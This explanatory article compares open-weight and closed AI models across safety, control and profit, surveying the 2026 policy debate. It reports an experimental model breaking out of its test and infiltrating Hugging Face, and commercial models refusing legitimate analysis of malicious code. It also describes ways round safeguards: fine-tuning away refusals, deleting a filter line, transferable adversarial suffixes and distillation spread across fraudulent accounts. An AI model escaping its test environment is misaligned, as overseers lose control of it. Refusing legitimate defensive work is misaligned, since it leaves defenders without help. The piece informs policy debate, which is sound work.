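# Open-weight versus closed AI models: the arguments over safety and control

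## What "open" and "closed" mean for an AI model

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is open-weight if its developer publishes its weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone can then download the model, run it and change it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access to the model.

The American companies OpenAI and Anthropic keep their most powerful models closed, while Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai publish weights. Some companies do both. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, and Z.ai has kept at least one of its image-reading models closed. Open-weight models are also widely used. In *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, Hall cited Mozilla figures for August 2026 showing that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that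 resells access to many models, were Chinese and open-weight.

Developers of open-weight and closed models each say their approach is safer. Judging these claims requires knowing what each kind of developer gives users and what it can still do after release.

### Weights, fine-tuning and distillation

Today's AI models are neural networks, made of layers of small processing units with connections of varying strength between them. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, software repeatedly compares the model's output with examples and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, using billions or trillions of examples. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

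All that spending produces a file. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters (the learned numbers, nearly all of them weights) and takes up 1.51 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). It would fit on a large external hard drive. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model, which engineers call inference. Inference doesn't change the weights.

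Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples, chosen to add a skill or alter a behavior. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write medical notes. Developers use the same technique to train refusals, so that the model politely declines a request for help with a weapon. But a trained refusal is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned. Much of the safety dispute stems from the fact that anyone who has those weights can remove the refusal with more fine-tuning.

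Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. DeepSeek, for example, fine-tuned other models on worked answers from its reasoning model, R1. Bengio and colleagues cite a reported cost of about $10,000 for one such round, not counting the student's original training. Because the student learns from the teacher's answers and doesn't need its weights, a rival can copy some of a closed model's abilities by sending it many questions, even if the weights stay private.

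### One request, two routes

Suppose a security engineer finds a suspicious script on a company server and wants an AI model to explain what it does.

With a closed model, the engineer pastes the script into a chat page or has a program send it through an API (application programming interface), a set of rules by which one piece of software sends requests to another. Either way, the script goes from the company to servers the developer controls. The developer knows which account sent it and can refuse to serve that account. A filter, usually a separate program, can screen the text and block it. Then inference runs, and the model produces either an explanation or a refusal it was trained to give. A second filter can check the answer before it is sent back.

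The developer can also retain customer data. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it requires 30-day retention of customer data for its model Fable 5 so that it can study and shut down jailbreaks, which are tricks that get past a model's safeguards. The engineer sees none of this. They can reword the request, and some services let customers fine-tune a model through the API, but the developer sets the terms and customers don't get access to the weights. The developer may also change or retire the model next month.

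A model may refuse a legitimate user's request. In the summer of 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a test and infiltrated Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish their weights. Hugging Face's staff first tried to investigate the attack with commercial American models. Hall reports that those models refused to analyse some of the malicious code. The staff then turned to a Chinese open-weight model.

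On this second route, the engineer downloads the weights and runs inference on the company's own hardware, so the script stays within the company. The developer never sees the request and cannot log or block it, and the only filters are those the engineer's company installs. The downloaded model still has its trained refusals, but the engineer can remove them by fine-tuning or download a copy from which someone else has already removed them. NIST (2026), the American standards institute, noted in its evaluation of GLM-5.2 that users who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, even if those safeguards resist jailbreak prompts. The person who wrote the suspicious script has the same options.

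Few people own machines that can run the largest open-weight models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters in a 1.56-terabyte download, far more than a desktop computer can run. Many users of open-weight models therefore rent them from an outside host. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, recorded that OpenRouter already listed seven providers of Kimi K3 on the day Moonshot published the weights, most of them charging Moonshot's own price. Such a host can see and log requests much as a closed developer can, but a dissatisfied customer can switch to another host and keep using the same model.

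| | Closed model | Open-weight model on an outside host | Open-weight model on the user's hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the request | The developer | The host | The user |
| Who can refuse it | The developer, by account bans, filters and trained refusals | The host, by bans and filters; trained refusals work until someone removes them | No outsider; trained refusals work until the user removes them |
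| Who can log it | The developer | The host | The user |
| Who can change the model | The developer | The host, and customers if the host allows it | The user |
| Who can withdraw it | The developer, for everyone | The host, from its own service only | The user alone |

### The range of release options

Bengio and colleagues describe seven levels of access that developers can choose from, and the first four count as closed. At the first level, outsiders cannot use the model at all, as with Google's Flamingo. At the second, they can use it only through a single hosted application, as with the image generator Midjourney. The third is an API, which lets customers build the model into their own products; Anthropic sold Claude 4 this way. The fourth also lets customers fine-tune the model through the API, as OpenAI allowed with GPT-5.

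Developers of more open models let people download the weights, as Meta did with Llama 4 and DeepSeek did with R1. The research collaboration BigScience released BLOOM's weights, training data and code, under a licence that restricts certain uses. The most open releases include weights, data and code, with no restrictions on use.

A developer also chooses who gets access and when. It can reserve a model's most dangerous abilities for vetted users such as security teams (trusted access), or widen access in steps and watch the effects of each (staged release). Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, analyses a combination of the two, in which selected defenders get a model early and the public gets it later. Commey also compares hosting a model with releasing its weights. A provider that hosts its model can monitor users, cut them off and withdraw the model, but users expose their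 prompts to that provider, and enforcement may end up in one company's hands. If the weights are downloadable, people can audit and adapt the model locally, but they can alter its safeguards just as directly.

### The point of no return

A developer can change most of these choices later, by restricting or closing an API or by releasing what it had withheld. But Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, treats publishing the weights as the critical boundary. After that, the developer can no longer update filters, revoke access, watch for patterns of misuse or shut the system down on copies that others hold.

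Hosting sites can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual wrongdoers, but it doesn't remove copies on private disks or other sites. When the developer of a closed model fixes a flaw, every user gets the fix, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people install it. Copies can spread quickly. The Hugging Face page for Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* showed 410,074 downloads in one month, along with 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones.

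This is why so much of the argument concerns the period just before release. Z.ai offered GLM-5.2 to paying subscribers on 13 June 2026 and published the weights on 16 June, so it had three days to reconsider publishing them based on outside use.

Permanence can be useful, because a business that builds on downloaded weights cannot lose them to a price rise or a change of policy. Closed weights can also permanently leave the developer's control if someone steals them. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, though they cite research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

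### Why open weights are not open source

Journalists and companies often call any downloadable model "open source". The Open Source Initiative (OSI) objects to this usage. The OSI is the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, and in October 2024 it announced a definition for AI based on four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes.

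The OSI argues that these freedoms mean little unless people have the materials a developer would use to modify the system. Its definition lists these as the parameters, the complete code used to train and run the system, and "data information", which is a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The description must cover where the data came from, how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it, and where others can obtain any of it that is public or for sale.

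The definition does not require the training data itself. In *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) argues that training data is not equivalent to source code, and that practitioners do not necessarily use it when they modify a trained model. This compromise was contentious. In *OSI board AMA at All Things Open*, Brockmeier (2024) reported that the OSI's board spent much of a public session on concerns about the new definition, one day after its announcement.

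An open-weight release typically includes the model's parameters but not the training code or most of the information about the training data. A researcher can then test and change what the model does, but can do little to trace a behaviour to its origin. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) contrasts this with Olmo, a language model from the research institute Ai2. Because Ai2 released the full training dataset and snapshots of the model during training, researchers could insert new information into the data and observe how the model memorised or forgot it.

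Open-weight models also differ in their licences. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, one of the most permissive in software, but even a permissive licence covers only what the developer releases. Moonshot AI wrote its own, more restrictive terms for Kimi K3. Willison gives the company credit for calling the model "open weight" and never "open source".

The OSI exists to promote open source, and its complaint is more about freedom and scrutiny than misuse. Releasing a fully open model is as irreversible as releasing an open-weight one, and it gives everyone more to work with, not only honest researchers.

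### Safety, control and profit

Three questions run together in this debate: whether a model is safe, who controls it, and who makes money from it.

A model's safety depends on what it can do and on whether its safeguards hold. Publishing the weights affects both but doesn't determine either. Anthropic, which sells closed models, concedes that probably no provider can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. An open-weight model too weak to help with anything dangerous stays fairly harmless even after someone removes its refusals.

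Control is about who decides how a model is used. The developer of a closed model decides, unless a government intervenes. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for all its customers in June 2026 under a US government order and restored it about two weeks later (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). When the weights can be downloaded, the user decides, subject to licence terms that criminals will ignore.

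A company that sells access loses a sale whenever a customer switches to a free download, so Anthropic's warnings about open weights also suit its business. Companies that publish weights have commercial interests too. Under the Kimi K3 licence, any company that sells access to models and whose group revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot AI before using the model commercially. The blog Interconnected calls that threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Cloud companies and chip makers also gain from open weights, because downloaded models need hardware to run on.

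Public statements often mix separate questions. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) contains examples from both camps. Companies that favour open weights move within a few lines from security breaches at closed developers to weak competition. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discusses the danger of cyberattacks and biological attacks alongside the danger of authoritarian governments building stronger models than the United States. These worries may all be justified, but they need different evidence. A breach at a closed developer does not show that the market lacks competition, and a safety warning can be true even if whoever gives it has a commercial motive.

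### The sequence of events in 2026

- **April:** Anthropic withholds its new model Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability and gives it to selected partners.
- **12 June:** The US government orders Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disables both for everyone.
- **16 June:** Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.2.
- **24 July:** Microsoft and other companies, 235 signatories in all by early August, defend open weights in an open letter.
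- **27 July:** Moonshot AI publishes the weights of Kimi K3.
- **14 August:** Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 and holds back the weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

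## The case for restricted access

People who favour restricted access expect safeguards to fail sometimes. Their case rests on a closed developer's ability to notice the misuse, fix the flaw and, if that doesn't work, switch the model off. A developer gives up this ability by publishing the weights. For a model that could help someone shut down a hospital network or make a deadly virus, they argue that this loss outweighs the benefits of openness.

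### The layers of control

Closed developers stack several safeguards, so that a request that slips past one may still run into another.

| Layer | With a closed model | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The model declines dangerous requests | They last until someone fine-tunes them away |
| Filters on requests and answers | Separate programs block dangerous text on its way in or out | Whoever runs the model decides whether to use any |
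| Account monitoring | The developer looks for suspicious sign-ups, payments and patterns of requests | The developer sees nothing, though an outside host might |
| Bans | The developer shuts out an abusive customer | The customer runs a private copy |
| Rate limits | A cap on requests slows large-scale misuse | Only hardware and money limit use |
| Patches | One fix reaches every user | A fix reaches only those who install it |
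| Withdrawal | The developer switches the model off for everyone | Existing copies keep working |

Safety filters are easy to remove because they are separate from the model's weights. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose safety filter a user could remove by deleting one line of code.

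Fine-tuning takes more work. Seger and colleagues thought it required about the knowledge taught in a graduate machine learning course, plus a suitable set of examples and some computing power. But it can do more damage, because it can restore abilities the developer trained out of the model or add new ones. A developer that keeps its model closed and sells fine-tuning through its API can inspect a customer's training examples before using them.

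Monitoring matters because one request often reveals little. A question about a software flaw could come from a student, but it is more suspicious if the same account then asks how to exploit that flaw on hundreds of machines. Stout, who opposes restrictions on open weights, agrees in *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) that the owner of an API can see account creation, payment signals and query patterns long before a regulator could. But he also cites Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese developers had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, and spreading requests this thinly is an obvious way around a cap on any one account. Anthropic detected the operation, which nobody could have done with a downloaded model, but only after the developers had obtained the answers.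 Stout concludes that closed developers should secure their own services before anyone restricts open models.

An ordinary software update usually improves a program for its user, but a safety patch to an AI model often removes an ability. Seger and colleagues point out that people who want that ability have a reason to keep the old version.

Publishing one model's weights can also weaken the safeguards on others. Researchers used the weights of two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to compute strings of characters that make a model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. According to Seger and colleagues, the same strings worked on the closed models GPT-4, Bard and Claude. Private weights had not protected those models from the attack, although their developers could respond to it centrally.

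### The irreversibility argument

The central argument for restricted access can be laid out in steps:

1. Before release, a developer cannot discover everything a model can do or everything people will do with it.
2. Some of the harms it might miss are catastrophic.
3. If a closed release turns out to be a mistake, the developer can restrict or withdraw the model.
4. If an open release turns out to be a mistake, nobody can recall the copies.
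5. Waiting costs less than the harm it is likely to prevent.
6. Therefore, while the danger remains uncertain, the developer should keep the weights private.

Seger and colleagues support the first premise by noting that developers have often discovered a model's abilities only after deploying it. Users of a published model can also fine-tune it or connect it to other tools, so tests before release cover only part of what it may later do.

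The third premise is a little too strong. Withdrawing a closed model stops further use, but it doesn't repair damage already done with it or recover answers that a rival has used for distillation.

Most of the disagreement is over the fifth premise. Suppose *p* is the chance that publishing now would be a serious mistake, *H* is the harm if it is, and *q* is the chance that waiting would prevent that harm. Waiting makes sense if *p* × *q* × *H* is greater than the benefit people lose in the meantime. Before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, the blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated a 10% chance that people would regret the release and a 2% chance that it would prove a rather serious mistake. If waiting had an even chance of preventing the harm from a serious mistake, that harm would have to be more than 100 times the benefit lost by waiting. A pandemic would easily be that harmful,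 but a modest rise in online fraud might not be.

Delaying a model's release can cause permanent losses. If a hospital suffers a break-in during the delay because it lacked a model that would have found the weak spot, a later release can't undo the harm. The argument usually treats the losses from delay as small and temporary, such as a hospital going without a useful model for six months. Anyone who relies on the fifth premise has to count the permanent losses too.

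They also need some reason to think the delay will achieve something. If another developer publishes an equally capable model in three months, holding back the first one gains three months at most. In July 2026, Interconnects' *Kimi K3* put the gap between open and closed models at perhaps three to five months. Its author expected open models to pass every important threshold eventually, whatever the law, but still called it "an incredibly safe equilibrium" for the best models to be available under control several months before similar open ones. The author worried that heavy regulation would persuade people they no longer needed to prepare. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* assumes a lead of about six months and says that well-behaved closed models could use it to warn of dangers and help plan for them. Its author would also rather wait and see before banning open weights.

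Critics put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that regulators should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only if they pose an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. It calls for a minimum level of confidence in the evidence before any restriction, on the grounds that many arguments for a pause rest on speculative projections. Supporters of restricted access think uncertainty about the danger is a reason to wait, because a withheld model can be released later but a released one cannot be recalled.

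### Seger and colleagues' 2023 paper

Seger and colleagues, led by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, wrote the first full academic statement of the case for restricted access. They used "open-source" for what are now called open-weight models. They accepted that openness had so far brought substantial net benefits in most software and AI development, but argued that some highly capable models would soon be too risky to release with open weights, "at least initially".

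The paper focuses mainly on extreme risks, meaning significant physical harm or disruption to key functions of society. One definition it cites sets the scale at tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. According to the paper, the models of 2023 arguably fell short of this level, but it was prudent to assume that the next generation might reach it.

One argument for restricting access is that cost is unlikely to keep attackers out. By one estimate, Meta spent between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train the largest Llama 2 model, but running it cost between 0.2 and 6 cents per 750-word prompt. An attacker looking for one critical flaw in a power grid might need only a few successful answers.

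In replying to advocates of openness, Seger and colleagues draw on earlier work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe about when publishing a technology helps defenders more than attackers. That depends on whether each side could have got the knowledge anyway, whether it can use what it learns, how many people will work on defences, whether good fixes exist, and how easily those fixes spread. These factors tend to favour defenders in ordinary software, where attackers can often find a flaw without help, programmers can usually fix it completely, and automatic updates deliver the fix. They favour defenders less with AI models, because researchers often can't locate the source of a bad behaviour inside a model, their fixes tend to be partial, and nobody can make users install them. Seger and colleagues call their conclusion tentative because the balance will differ from model to model.

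They also looked for ways to get the benefits of openness without publishing the weights. A developer could give chosen auditors a private download or a special research API, widen access in stages, or pay members of the public who report safety problems. Some models could become safe to publish later, once society had better defences. Finally, they recommended that governments oversee open models and, where the stakes are high enough, enforce safety measures through liability, licensing or fines.

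The argument was a forecast about models that did not yet exist, and no record of catastrophic misuse supported it. It also gave developers no way to tell when to release a model.

### Amodei's statement of 27 July 2026

On the day Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, Anthropic published a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, and some people accused Anthropic of wanting such a ban to protect its business. *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026) noted that Anthropic was the only major AI lab that hadn't signed the open letter in defence of open weights.

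Amodei wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, then described two scenarios he fears.

He mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States and use them to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. He considers it irrelevant whether such models have open weights. The most dangerous one might be trained in secret and given only to the Chinese army and security services.

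His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning they pursue aims their developers didn't intend. He thinks open weights may carry a higher risk here, because guardrails and monitoring are very difficult to apply and nobody can withdraw the weights. But he says barring American businesses from using the models would not help, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them.

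He proposes three measures:

- **Chips:** the United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling and other workarounds.
- **Distillation:** it should deter industrial-scale distillation, which he says can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of American ones.
- **Testing:** all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should go through mandatory safety testing before release.

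Amodei agrees with the open letter that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for some uses and give customers more control. He disputes its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely in each case, and wants testing to settle both questions.

The first two measures would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors whether or not those companies publish weights, so the measures would benefit Anthropic commercially. Amodei says that protecting American AI companies from competition has never been his goal. The third measure would also apply to Anthropic, but it might be harder for open-weight developers to meet. If testers assume that users will remove a published model's refusals, a very capable model could pass as a closed release but fail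 as an open one.

### Why biology may favour the attacker

Amodei uses biology as an example of how broad access could go wrong. He worries that sufficiently capable models could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic-level weapon using widely available materials. He says defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the US government's programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines.

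A biological attack takes fewer steps than the defense against it. An attacker needs to make one working virus and release it, and infected people then spread it. Defenders have to notice the outbreak, identify the virus, develop a vaccine or drug, test it on people, manufacture it and get it to whole populations. A capable model might help them design the vaccine or drug faster, but testing, manufacturing and distributing it would still take time. In software, by contrast, a company can sometimes write a fix and send it to millions of machines within days.

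If this is right, giving everyone the same model helps attackers more than defenders, because attackers can use it immediately while defenders still have to build factories. Even a short delay could help if governments used it to stockpile protective equipment and improve outbreak detection.

The argument depends on the model supplying something an attacker lacks. A person with good instructions but no laboratory skill may still fail. Seger and colleagues reported that in 2023 Anthropic thought AI's help with biological misuse was probably small but could become substantial within two or three years. *When is it important that open weight models aren't released* recounts that when Anthropic released Opus 4 in 2025, it said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. That is a reason for caution, but it is weaker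 evidence than a finding that the model does help. The evidence for open models was thinner still. In July 2026, thezvi complained that standard biological-risk tests for them were missing altogether.

### Brockman and Ball

*The Defender's Window*, an August 2026 post by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, makes a similar argument about time in computer security. Brockman wrote that OpenAI had begun earlier that year to release its cyber capabilities "only to trusted defenders". Since then, other companies had published open-weight models whose hacking skills were only a few months behind. He expected the next of these to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He didn't name that model, but his post linked to Z.ai's GLM-5.3, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills*.

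Brockman wants organisations to use AI to find and fix their own weaknesses during the months of advantage, and doesn't ask for a ban. He recommends OpenAI's products, so his warning is also a sales pitch, though he adds that there are plenty of competitors. OpenAI's own closed model carried out the attack on Hugging Face that prompted his post, and Brockman concedes that the company had underestimated its models' real-world cyber capabilities. Restricting access can keep a model from outside attackers, but it didn't stop this one from getting out of its test environment.

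Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who is now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, made a more hesitant version of this case after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. In a post of 17 July that onusoz (2026) reproduced, Ball wrote that open models of this capability probably make the world "a bit more dangerous", though not enough for people to notice, and that more capable ones would eventually make it noticeably more dangerous. In a follow-up that thezvi quotes, he said that without a major technical breakthrough in safety, the national security implications of publishing the most advanced models' weights would become "simply too severe", but added, "I don’t think we’re there yet". His view predates his job at OpenAI, as he wrote in 2024 that such a day might come and would be a sad one.

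He also argued on economic grounds that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist", because free alternatives discourage companies from investing in better models. Stout replies that free software has often created new business, as when Linux became the basis for Android and much of cloud computing. Interconnects agrees with Ball about the effect on investment but welcomes it, because slower progress would give society more time to adapt. Ball's economic point therefore adds little support to the safety case, since someone who wants to delay dangerous capabilities might see a fall in investment as an advantage.

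### By choice, by law or above a threshold

Supporters of restricted access differ over who should impose the restriction and on which models.

Some developers restrict access by choice. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months. On 30 November the company went further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). A company can make or reverse such a decision quickly. But the decision does not bind competitors, and Moonshot was free to publish Kimi K3 whatever Anthropic did with Mythos.

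A law could bind everyone within a country's reach, but legal proposals differ widely in their targets. Several people who worry about open weights oppose the bluntest proposals. Neither Ball nor thezvi supports the ban on Chinese open models that the Trump administration was reported to be considering in July. Stout doubts that existing powers are broad enough for such a ban. For instance, putting a Chinese developer on the US export blacklist doesn't stop an American from downloading a public file. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Others want the law to stop the development of the most advanced models altogether, which would affect closed developers first. danielms (2026), who discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models, supports this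 in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* and says it doesn't require banning open weights.

The most common position is that developers should withhold weights only above some level of danger. Seger and colleagues hold this view, as does Ball. CFG's *Beyond the binary* proposes letting developers share more capable models under the right conditions and restricting access where there is a credible threat of misuse. Amodei's testing proposal also fits this position, since he wants to use test results to determine whether an open model poses an added risk.

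Restricting access requires a threshold for when a model is too dangerous to release openly, and developers have mostly set their own. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* defines a "High" level of hacking ability, at which the company plans extra safeguards, as being able to develop working attacks on well-defended systems through previously unknown flaws, or to give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that no shared standard guides the decision to publish weights. In July 2025 OpenAI delayed its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, for more safety tests and deliberately fine-tuned a copy to perform malicious tasks. It concluded that the model did not pose substantially greater danger and published the weights. Hundreds of versions without the safeguards have since appeared.

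## The case for open weights

Supporters of open weights accept that some users will misuse published models. They think it is at least as dangerous for a few companies to hold the most capable AI systems where nobody else can examine, repair or replace them. In July 2026 much of the American technology industry signed a letter making that case.

### The letter of 24 July 2026

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a three-page open letter, is the industry's answer to the debate in Washington over whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3. The letter does not name China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it in his first post on X and added that the world needs both closed and open models at the frontier (Lichtenberg, *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, 2026).

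The copy Nvidia posted on the first day had 25 signatories, including Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. Google and OpenAI, which mostly sell closed models, joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. Microsoft said on 3 August that there were more than 270 signatories. Anthropic did not sign. Many signatories benefit from free models because they sell chips, hosting or software.

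The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". They write that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them, and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. But they deny that closed models are safe by default, because these "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". If most of the economy relies on a few closed models, one company's breach or bad decision hurts everyone who depends on its models.

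They ask the government to widen access to computing power for startups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". They also defend distillation as a normal technique, and want targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful copying of closed models.

The letter doesn't commit anyone to publish a model, so OpenAI and Google could sign it and still keep their best models private. It also doesn't set a level of danger at which a developer should withhold weights.

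### Inspection by outsiders

An outsider who wants to check a closed developer's safety claims can question the model only through whatever filters and hidden instructions the company has added. With the weights, an auditor can run the model without them, as often as they like, and compare its behaviour with the developer's promises. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that testers can also attack the model with the same tools a criminal would use. Tse, Galeev and their colleagues work at Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and at Z.ai, which has a stake in the debate because it publishes weights, but most of their paper is about the dangers of open weights.

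Stanley (2025), writing for the American Civil Liberties Union in *Open vs. Closed*, makes the civil-liberties argument for open weights. Users quickly found that DeepSeek's models censored topics such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, and the search company Perplexity then fine-tuned a version of R1 to remove the censorship. Stanley is unsure how thorough such repairs are, because there may be little left to restore if a developer deleted the material from the original training data. Users could also have discovered the censorship in a closed chatbot by asking about Tiananmen, but they needed the weights to try to remove it.

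The signatories expect this wide community to develop safeguards as well as find flaws, but the safeguards are less certain. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) supports more work on them but warns that private companies currently have limited incentives to do it. As a result, some of the flaws outsiders find may go unfixed.

Seger and colleagues propose instead that developers let auditors download the model privately, which would allow much of the same testing. But the developer would choose the auditors, and a company with something to hide has reason to choose lenient ones.

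### Equal tools for defenders

Attackers already use advanced AI, so supporters of open weights argue that the people protecting a network need models of similar ability to detect attacks, rehearse them and respond. If only closed models are good enough, defenders have to rely on models whose safeguards may block their work because it resembles an attacker's.

Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) accepts the common complaint that open-weight models lack the guardrails of closed ones, but notes that guardrails can stop people from finding and patching security holes. Hugging Face had a similar problem in July 2026, when commercial models refused part of its work on an intrusion into its systems. On 27 July, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose founding members include SpaceXAI and Thinking Machines, to press for treating open models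 as "defensive assets, not liabilities".

Equal ability doesn't strictly require open weights, because a closed developer could give vetted security teams a version of its model with fewer refusals, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. Supporters of open weights can answer that a small hospital or a foreign software project may never be approved, and that a team handling stolen passwords or live attack code may not want to send them to another company.

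The signatories make their argument about cybersecurity and don't mention biological weapons, where Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks attackers have the advantage. Even if the signatories are right about software, their argument supports publishing models with strong hacking skills more than models with strong biology skills.

### Dispersal of power

The argument from power predates the letter: Howard (2023) made it in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, in response to proposals to license the development of the most capable models. He compared a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, because nobody can guarantee that it will never be used to do harm. If a regulator insists on that guarantee, developers can only keep the full model private and sell the public a narrow, supervised service. Their staff can still fine-tune the full model, study its weights and use it to build the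 next one, so everyone else falls further behind.

Howard expected people who want power to try to get the full model anyway. Rich companies and governments could train their own, which he estimated would cost about $100 million. Others would steal the weights, bribe or blackmail staff, or work their way into senior jobs at the companies and the agencies that oversee them. The technology would end up with the wealthy and the unscrupulous, and he feared that such groups "could become more powerful than any state".

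He wanted governments to regulate how people use AI and leave its development alone. That meant holding people liable for harm, making operators disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and securing the places where damage could happen, such as laboratories with machines that print DNA.

Others share Howard's concern but not all of his conclusions. Stanley asks whether language models will be a centralised technology like nuclear power or a dispersed one like solar. He argues that openness spreads scarce expertise, which leads to more models, each with less influence. The NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, found that open weights shift control of the market away from a few large developers, but it also listed risks to national security and civil rights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* observes that keeping some models closed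 might "concentrate large amounts of power", while publishing others might enable severe misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats open weights as critical for poorer regions to take part in AI development.

Releasing a model's weights disperses less power than one might hope, because few organisations can run a model the size of Kimi K3, and fewer can train its successor. Ben Brooks, a Harvard researcher who used to lead public policy at the open-model developer Stability AI, supports openness at the frontier. But he concedes in AI Frontiers that perhaps only a few well-funded firms will be able to build such models, and that they may share them only for a time. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) takes both the dangers of advanced AI and the concentration of power seriously. He proposes a research commons with the resources to compete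 with the large companies, rather than "openness at all costs".

Dispersing power also means giving some of it to people who will abuse it. Howard replies that most people aren't malicious and would use AI to create and protect, so society's combined expertise would outmatch the few attackers. This is plausible for online fraud, where banks and security companies can learn from each attempt, but less reassuring for a pandemic, which a single attacker could start.

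### Independence from the provider

A business that builds on a closed model depends on the provider's prices and rules, and on its continued interest in offering the model. The signatories want customers to control their own data, adapt models and run them wherever they choose. James Landay, a director of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, calls a closed model behind an API "the ultimate walled garden" in *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (Stanford HAI, 2026). He says that the longer customers stay, the more of their history the company holds and the harder it becomes to leave. He cites the US order that took two Anthropic models offline as a preview of how governments might use access to models in trade disputes.

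Customers can also lose a model they rely on when its provider replaces it with a new version. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could tell if numbers were prime. Performance varied by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. A company that had checked the March version for some task would have had to check the June version too.

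The provider cannot change a model that a user has already downloaded, and the model keeps working when the provider's service or the internet connection fails. Running it locally also avoids the delay of sending a request to a distant server and waiting for the reply. Brookings gives the example of a search and rescue drone, for which even a few tens of milliseconds is too long.

But a frozen model doesn't improve, and a business that wants the next version still depends on the developer's willingness to publish it and on its licence. The argument is also more about control than safety, except where a failure would hurt people, as it might in a hospital that had built its emergency procedures around a model.

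### How far the comparison with software holds

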